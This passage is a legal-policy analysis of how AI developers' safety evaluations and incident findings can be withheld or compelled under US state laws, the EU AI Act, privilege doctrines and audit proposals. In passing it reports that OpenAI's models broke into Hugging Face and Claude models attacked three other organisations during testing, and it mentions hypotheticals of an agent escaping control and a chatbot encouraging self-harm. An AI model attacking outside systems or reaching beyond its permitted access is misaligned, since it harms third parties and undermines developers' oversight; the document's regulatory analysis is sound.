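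The two states also differ in what their agencies may share with other government bodies. New York's office can share summaries about internal use, including with the attorney general, who can sue the developer. California's list of documents that officials may share includes incident reports and employees' complaints but not these summaries.

An exemption from public-records laws binds the agency but not a court, so a family suing a developer can still ask the developer for its copy of whatever it sent to the state. SB 53 requires the developer to keep for five years the unredacted version of anything it published with redactions, so the family knows that the missing text exists.

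Confidentiality can make companies more forthcoming with regulators, but then the public has to trust regulators to act on what they read. California plans to publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028, but neither publication has to describe a particular evaluation. Even information about how a government tests AI can be hard to get. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing programme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

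### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission may soon test how much an AI developer can withhold. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three other organisations during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

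Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings is a step towards a fine of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, but it barely changes what the Commission can ask for, because Article 5(2) of its implementing regulation already lets it use its investigative powers beforehand.

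The implementing regulation has detailed rules on business secrets but none on legal privilege. The table is based on the assumption, which no court has confirmed, that the Commission and the EU courts would apply the privilege rules from competition cases, including *Akzo Nobel*.

| What the Commission could request | Could the company withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Logs of what the AI agents did, and the settings of the test | No |
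| Contracts and messages with outside testers | Almost certainly not, though the Commission would have to protect business secrets in them |
| An evaluator's full report, including passages the company redacted from the public version | Probably not, unless the company commissioned it only to get an independent lawyer's advice for its defence |
| In-house lawyers' analysis of the incident | Probably not |
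| An outside law firm's advice on defending the case | Yes, if the lawyers may practise in the European Economic Area, but doubtful for a purely American team |
| An answer admitting that the company broke the Act | Probably, under a 1989 competition ruling, *Orkem*, that protects companies from having to confess |

Messages with outside testers could be especially revealing in Anthropic's case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the models could reach the internet because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a company hired to help test them. Article 91 requests go to the model's developer, so the Commission can ask Anthropic for its side of the correspondence but cannot use that article to demand Irregular's internal notes. The FTC can send demands to any person or company, so it has better access to evaluators' own records.

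In OpenAI's case, the Commission could ask for the full findings of the three outside researchers who investigated the break-in, though those findings cover only the seven agreed questions.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, it can ask for the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of its testers' activity. Privilege gives a developer little protection here, because the Commission would be producing its own evidence.

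Finding people to run these tests could be harder. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators have such contracts. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a developer could use it to object to their appointment.

A dispute over whether the AI Act applies may protect the companies more than privilege does. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this is a weak argument for applying the Act, since the Act defines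 such testing as something a developer plans and neither company planned to attack strangers. If the lawyers are right, the companies could challenge a regulator's right to ask questions instead of claiming privilege over particular answers.

If either company volunteered a privileged document to the AI Office, that document may have lost its protection in American courts. A document supplied in response to a formal request is more likely to have kept it. Cooperating early may therefore have carried a legal risk that waiting for the formal request would have avoided.

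### Drafts, legal analysis and tests that nobody wrote up

Developers that must disclose results rarely have to disclose how those results changed during drafting. If a law firm's comments lead an evaluator to replace a failure rate with the word "sometimes", the developer could summarise the final report for California without giving the number. The state might consider that misleading, but it would first have to learn that the draft existed. The FTC's assessor clause is stronger here because it requires the assessor to keep all relevant documents, which probably include drafts.

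Almost all of these laws still protect lawyers' own analysis. This protection matters little if the regulator has the test results, since its staff can work out whether the company broke the law. It matters more when the lawyers' memo contains the only written explanation of what went wrong. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that this happens after some data breaches, but it is unknown whether it happens at AI developers.

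If nobody wrote the findings down, a regulator has to rely on witnesses' memories. The FTC can question an evaluator under oath, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Witnesses may remember the main conclusion of a briefing but not 200 test results. The duty in Article 55 to document adversarial testing is a better remedy, because a developer that relied on an oral briefing would be breaking the Act. California's law is less demanding, because it requires a summary of the assessments a developer carries out under its framework, and the developer decides what to promise in that framework.

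The Commission can make up for some missing records by running its own tests. If OpenAI or Anthropic has kept the model involved in an incident, the Commission can measure how readily that model attacks other systems. But it cannot learn from the model what the testers noticed in July, whom they told, or what the company's lawyers advised them not to write down.

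## Proposals for a separate protection for safety assessments

Under the present rules, a company that wants a confidential assessment usually has to involve a lawyer. Some lawyers and scholars would protect the assessment itself, whoever commissions it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies avoid candid assessments because opponents can use the findings against them.
2. If the law protected the findings, assessments would be more candid.
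3. More candid assessments would reduce harm.
4. The reduction in harm would be worth more than the evidence that injured people, regulators and the public would lose.

### Doubts about each premise

Kosseff argued in *The Cybersecurity Privilege* (2016) that the risk of discovery discourages companies from hiring security experts. The Sedona Conference supports a new protection but calls this a "contestable assumption". The same risk could instead make a company spend more on security, because it knows a court may examine its planning after a breach. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues support Kosseff's claim for investigations after a breach, when lawyers often discourage written reports, but support it much less for tests done beforehand.

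The second premise resembles an argument that failed to persuade the U.S. Supreme Court in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), when it refused to protect confidential peer reviews of professors. The justices doubted that disclosure would make reviewers less frank and suggested that some might instead support their opinions with specific examples. Likewise, an assessor who expects a hostile reader might replace "dangerously weak" with the number of accounts that lack two-factor authentication. The Sedona Conference replies that confidentiality was not the norm in all faculty reviews, whereas companies guard their security assessments closely and already put lawyers in charge of them to keep them confidential.

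That reply helps to explain why companies write so little down, but assessors also have reasons to be lenient that a privilege would not remove. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in many industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

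The third premise fails if the company ignores the candid report. According to the FTC, Illuminate Education did too little about its vendor's warnings, even though they could be used against the company. A privilege would have given it less reason to act. Lawmakers can meet this objection by protecting assessments only if companies fix the problems found, as some have done for environmental audits.

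The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose that 100 companies would write a frank report under the present rules, and that a new privilege would persuade 20 more to do so. The companies' legal opponents would lose access to the 100 reports they could have obtained before. They would lose nothing when the 20 new reports stay confidential, because those reports would not otherwise exist. The privilege is worthwhile only if the 20 extra reports prevent enough harm to make up for the loss of the 100.

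Kosseff tests a proposed cybersecurity privilege against the four conditions that the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore set for any privilege. The fourth is that disclosure must injure the confidential relationship more than it helps the court reach the right result. Kosseff writes that the privilege meets all four conditions, but when he applies them he explains only the first three, though he argues elsewhere that the public interest in cybersecurity outweighs the general duty to give evidence.

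### Self-critical analysis

Some courts have recognised a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which covers the opinions and recommendations in an organisation's confidential self-reviews but not the facts. Several federal courts have rejected it, relying on the University of Pennsylvania case. They include a federal court in Illinois, which rejected the privilege in *Lund v. City of Rockford* (2017) after surveying what it called its "spotty history".

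This inconsistency defeats the purpose of the privilege, because a manager deciding whether to commission a frank review cannot know which court will later be asked to order its disclosure, or whether that court will recognize the privilege. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all".

A legislature can offer more certainty. In 2001, a Massachusetts legislative committee backed a bill to protect insurers' internal audits of their compliance with the law (Insurance Journal, 2001). A trade association said the bill would let insurers audit themselves without "creating a road map for trial lawyers". Documents from before the audit would have remained open to discovery.

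### Environmental audits and patient safety

Oregon passed the first state environmental audit privilege in 1993. The statute, ORS 468.963, protects the reports of audits that companies voluntarily conduct to check their compliance with environmental law. A factory that finds it has been discharging too much of a chemical can withhold the audit report, but not the monitoring data that the law requires it to keep. It can lose the privilege if the report shows a violation and the factory does not promptly begin to correct it and follow through with reasonable diligence. Because of this condition, the audit privilege answers the objection to the third premise better than attorney-client privilege does, since a client can ignore its lawyer's advice and still keep that advice confidential.

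Federal courts generally apply federal privilege law to federal claims under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, so a company with an Oregon privilege could still have to produce its audit in a federal case. A state privilege for AI audits would have the same limit.

The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy instead reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. This gives companies a reason to look for problems and report them to the agency, but it does not protect companies from private lawsuits.

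The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 (42 U.S.C. 299b-21 to 299b-26) protects the confidentiality of medical error analyses that hospitals and other providers prepare for, and report to, a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many providers and looks for patterns. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose, the hospital can withhold its analysis of why that happened. The patient can still get the medical record, which should show the dose. Sharing the analysis as the Act permits does not waive the protection, and prosecutors can obtain the analysis only in narrow circumstances.

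This arrangement suits hospitals because they have to keep medical records anyway. An injured patient can start from those records even if the hospital never shares its analysis. A company after a cyberattack may have overwritten its logs, and an AI developer may not have kept a transcript of every test. Copying the protection without a similar duty to keep records would leave injured people with much less evidence.

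### Three designs for cybersecurity

Kosseff proposes the broadest protection, covering security professionals' communications and written work before and after a breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved. Because no single licence defines the profession, he would extend the privilege to anyone doing security work. If a firm audited both a company's accounts and its network security, the privilege would cover only the security audit.

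The privilege would be absolute, except for work that furthered a crime or fraud. Kosseff models it on the psychotherapist privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1996 without letting judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because a patient who fears disclosure may avoid therapy, while a company with an intruder in its network has to investigate. Kosseff would accept a qualified privilege as a starting point if courts or legislators resisted an absolute one.

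The Sedona Conference drafted a qualified privilege based on the work product rule, but it would apply even when no litigation is expected and no lawyer is involved. It would cover documents prepared "in anticipation of or in response to a cybersecurity threat", and only the opinions, conclusions and evaluations in them. As with work product, an opponent who showed a substantial need could still obtain protected passages. The Conference illustrates this exception with the Experian case, in which the court left the Mandiant report protected partly because the customers could have their own expert study the same server images.

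The law firm Troutman Pepper's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019) raised several problems with an earlier draft. Almost all security work anticipates a threat, so courts would have to decide how immediate the threat must be. They would also have to separate facts from opinions in technical documents, which could produce more disputes than the present rules do. The firm also asked why cybersecurity should get special treatment when companies face the same uncertainty about other internal reviews.

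In its final version, the Conference replies that the present rules already cause such disputes, and that the draft uses familiar legal language to limit new ones. The Conference considers cybersecurity special because attacks are often crimes, sometimes backed by a foreign state, and it thinks the present rules treat the victims unfairly. That last argument would help an AI developer whose model had been stolen, but not one whose chatbot had harmed a user, because there the developer is the alleged wrongdoer.

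Schwarcz and colleagues think both proposals protect too many assessments and allow too little sharing of the results. Their interviews gave little reason to protect tests done before a breach, and companies might even pay consultants to run routine scans just to make the results confidential. Neither proposal would let a company share its findings with its insurer, auditor or business partners without risking waiver.

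One proposal would create a privilege that protects only the response to a breach. Any breach would trigger the privilege, whoever investigated it, and it would cover internal messages among technical staff as well as an outside assessor's report. Sharing the report would not waive the privilege, so an insurer could demand a copy before paying a claim. The proposal also includes a rule of evidence that would stop opponents from using a company's response to show that its earlier security was inadequate.

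In return, the company would have to disclose more facts. They describe three ways to do this:

- Congress could extend a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in any industry would then have to report serious incidents, including the weaknesses the attacker exploited and the defences that were in place.
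- A separate process, run by private firms or technology providers, could preserve server logs, disk images and other evidence for opponents to examine in discovery.
- Companies could have to use approved software that preserves the evidence and produces a partly automated report.

The first option is the weakest. The company would still decide what to collect and describe, as the researchers acknowledge, and a report to a government department does not by itself help a customer who is suing. The second gives customers the raw evidence, though they would have to pay an expert to interpret it. The proposal also depends on legislators adopting both parts. If they adopted the privilege without the disclosure duties, the company's opponents in litigation would lose the assessor's report and get nothing in return.

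| Design | What it protects | From whom | On what condition | What stays available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical analysis | Opinions and recommendations in a confidential internal review | Opponents in court | The court recognises the privilege | Facts |
| Oregon's environmental law | The report of a voluntary compliance audit | Private opponents and the state, with exceptions | Prompt correction of violations | Records the law requires, and the state's own observations |
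| Patient safety law of 2005 | Analyses reported to a patient safety organisation | Litigants and most government bodies, with exceptions | The provider prepares the analysis for such an organisation and reports it | Medical records and other original records |
| Kosseff | Security professionals' communications and work | Litigants and regulators | No use to further a crime or fraud | Facts from other sources |
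| Sedona Conference | Opinions and evaluations about a cyber threat | Litigants and regulators, unless they show substantial need | The company describes what it withholds | Logs, automated scans and other factual records |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Communications and reports made in response to a breach | Opponents in court, even after the company shares them | A breach has occurred | Earlier assessments and the required forensic evidence |

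In the Illuminate case, the design of the protection would have affected how much of the vendor's assessment the company could withhold from the FTC. Kosseff's privilege would probably have covered all of it. Under the Sedona Conference's draft, the company could probably have withheld the grade and the recommendations, but not a plain record of how the accounts were set up. The proposal by Schwarcz and colleagues would have protected none of the assessment, because the vendor did the work before any breach.

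### Evidence from published audits

Raji and colleagues also review two studies relevant to the harms of secrecy. A study of confidential factory audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose assessment of Facebook's privacy controls later looked too favourable, found that confidentiality kept other researchers and campaign groups from checking the auditors' work and limited how far the audits could improve conditions. Another found that auditors with a public reputation for accuracy produced more accurate audits than others, especially when they had conflicts of interest.

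Publishing inspection results does not always help. A study in Berlin found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when the authorities had to publish inspection results, but studies of similar schemes elsewhere found no benefit. Research on restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found that grades were inflated and inconsistent. Grading also took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

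None of these studies compares companies that have a privilege with companies that do not, so they cannot show whether a privilege increases candour. Such a comparison is difficult because researchers would need to read the reports that the privilege lets companies withhold. Counting audits would show whether companies conduct more of them, but not whether the audits are more candid. A fall in lawsuits would be poor evidence of greater safety, because a privilege makes lawsuits harder to win.

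### Proposals for AI

The phrase "AI privilege" can also refer to legal protection for people's conversations with chatbots, like the protection for conversations with lawyers or therapists. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, argues that such a privilege would be premature. It might cover a user's request for medical advice, but it would not cover an evaluator's report on how often the chatbot's advice was dangerous.

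The main proposals for AI audits would divide the findings between confidential and public documents. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the auditor would have to attest that the public summary was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. The full report would also list anything the auditor could not examine because the developer had refused access.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review recommend a superficially similar division for audits of bias in hiring software. The company first completes a privileged assessment and agrees on corrections, then prepares a summary for regulators as a separate project. This protects the company better, but without the auditor's assurance that the summary is fair, a reader could not tell whether the company had left out the worst result.

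A published summary partly answers the objection that secrecy harms the public. It does little to ease the fear behind the first premise, because someone suing the developer could still request the full report. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice. Without it, auditors might avoid the riskiest systems for fear that a developer would sue them over an honest but damaging result. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm within the audit's scope.

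Raji and colleagues propose a national registry of audit results. Every audit would produce a report, and the registry would offer a summary to the public or to people whose requests it approved. This would prevent a developer from commissioning three audits and mentioning only the most favorable one. If audits were voluntary, though, some developers might respond by not commissioning any.

A legal duty to hire an auditor removes that option. Under Illinois legislation described by DLA Piper (2026), the largest developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 to check whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor must have access to the unredacted material it reasonably needs, and its pay cannot depend on the result. But the developer still hires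 the auditor, and the environmental trial suggests this arrangement can make audits less accurate.

Federal proposals also include compulsory audits. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reports that a bill of July 2026 would require outside audits of leading developers. Under *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer complied with the law. A finding of inadequacy could be very useful to someone suing the developer, so the developer would have a strong reason to argue over the audit's wording.

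A bill in the California Legislature (2025) would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, give their reports to the companies they audit, and keep confidential information secret except in certain circumstances. It would also bar an auditor from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit. These rules address auditors' independence more than the public's lack of information, since a registry of auditors would reveal less than a registry of results.

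Raji and colleagues also point to a way to make secrecy temporary. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to correct the problems within 12 months. An AI registry could similarly delay publishing a flaw while the developer repaired it. This would give the developer a reason to act quickly, but a year is a long time to leave users unaware of a danger in a chatbot they use every day.

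Legislators could also adapt the protect-and-disclose proposal to AI, but they would first have to choose which event triggers the protection. *The Frontier Act* (2026), another House text, defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A privilege based on that definition would cover an investigation into an AI agent that escaped its developer's control. It would probably not cover an investigation into the death of one teenager who had used a chatbot, or a routine evaluation before release.

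In exchange for the privilege, the law could require the developer to preserve the model version, prompts, outputs and test settings. Opponents could then run their own tests while the evaluator's explanation of the failure stayed confidential. The law would also have to settle how to treat numerical results. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 60 of 2,000 conversations, the number looks like a fact but depends on someone's judgment of what counted as encouragement. A developer could call the number an opinion and withhold it unless the law required disclosure of both the count and the scoring rules.
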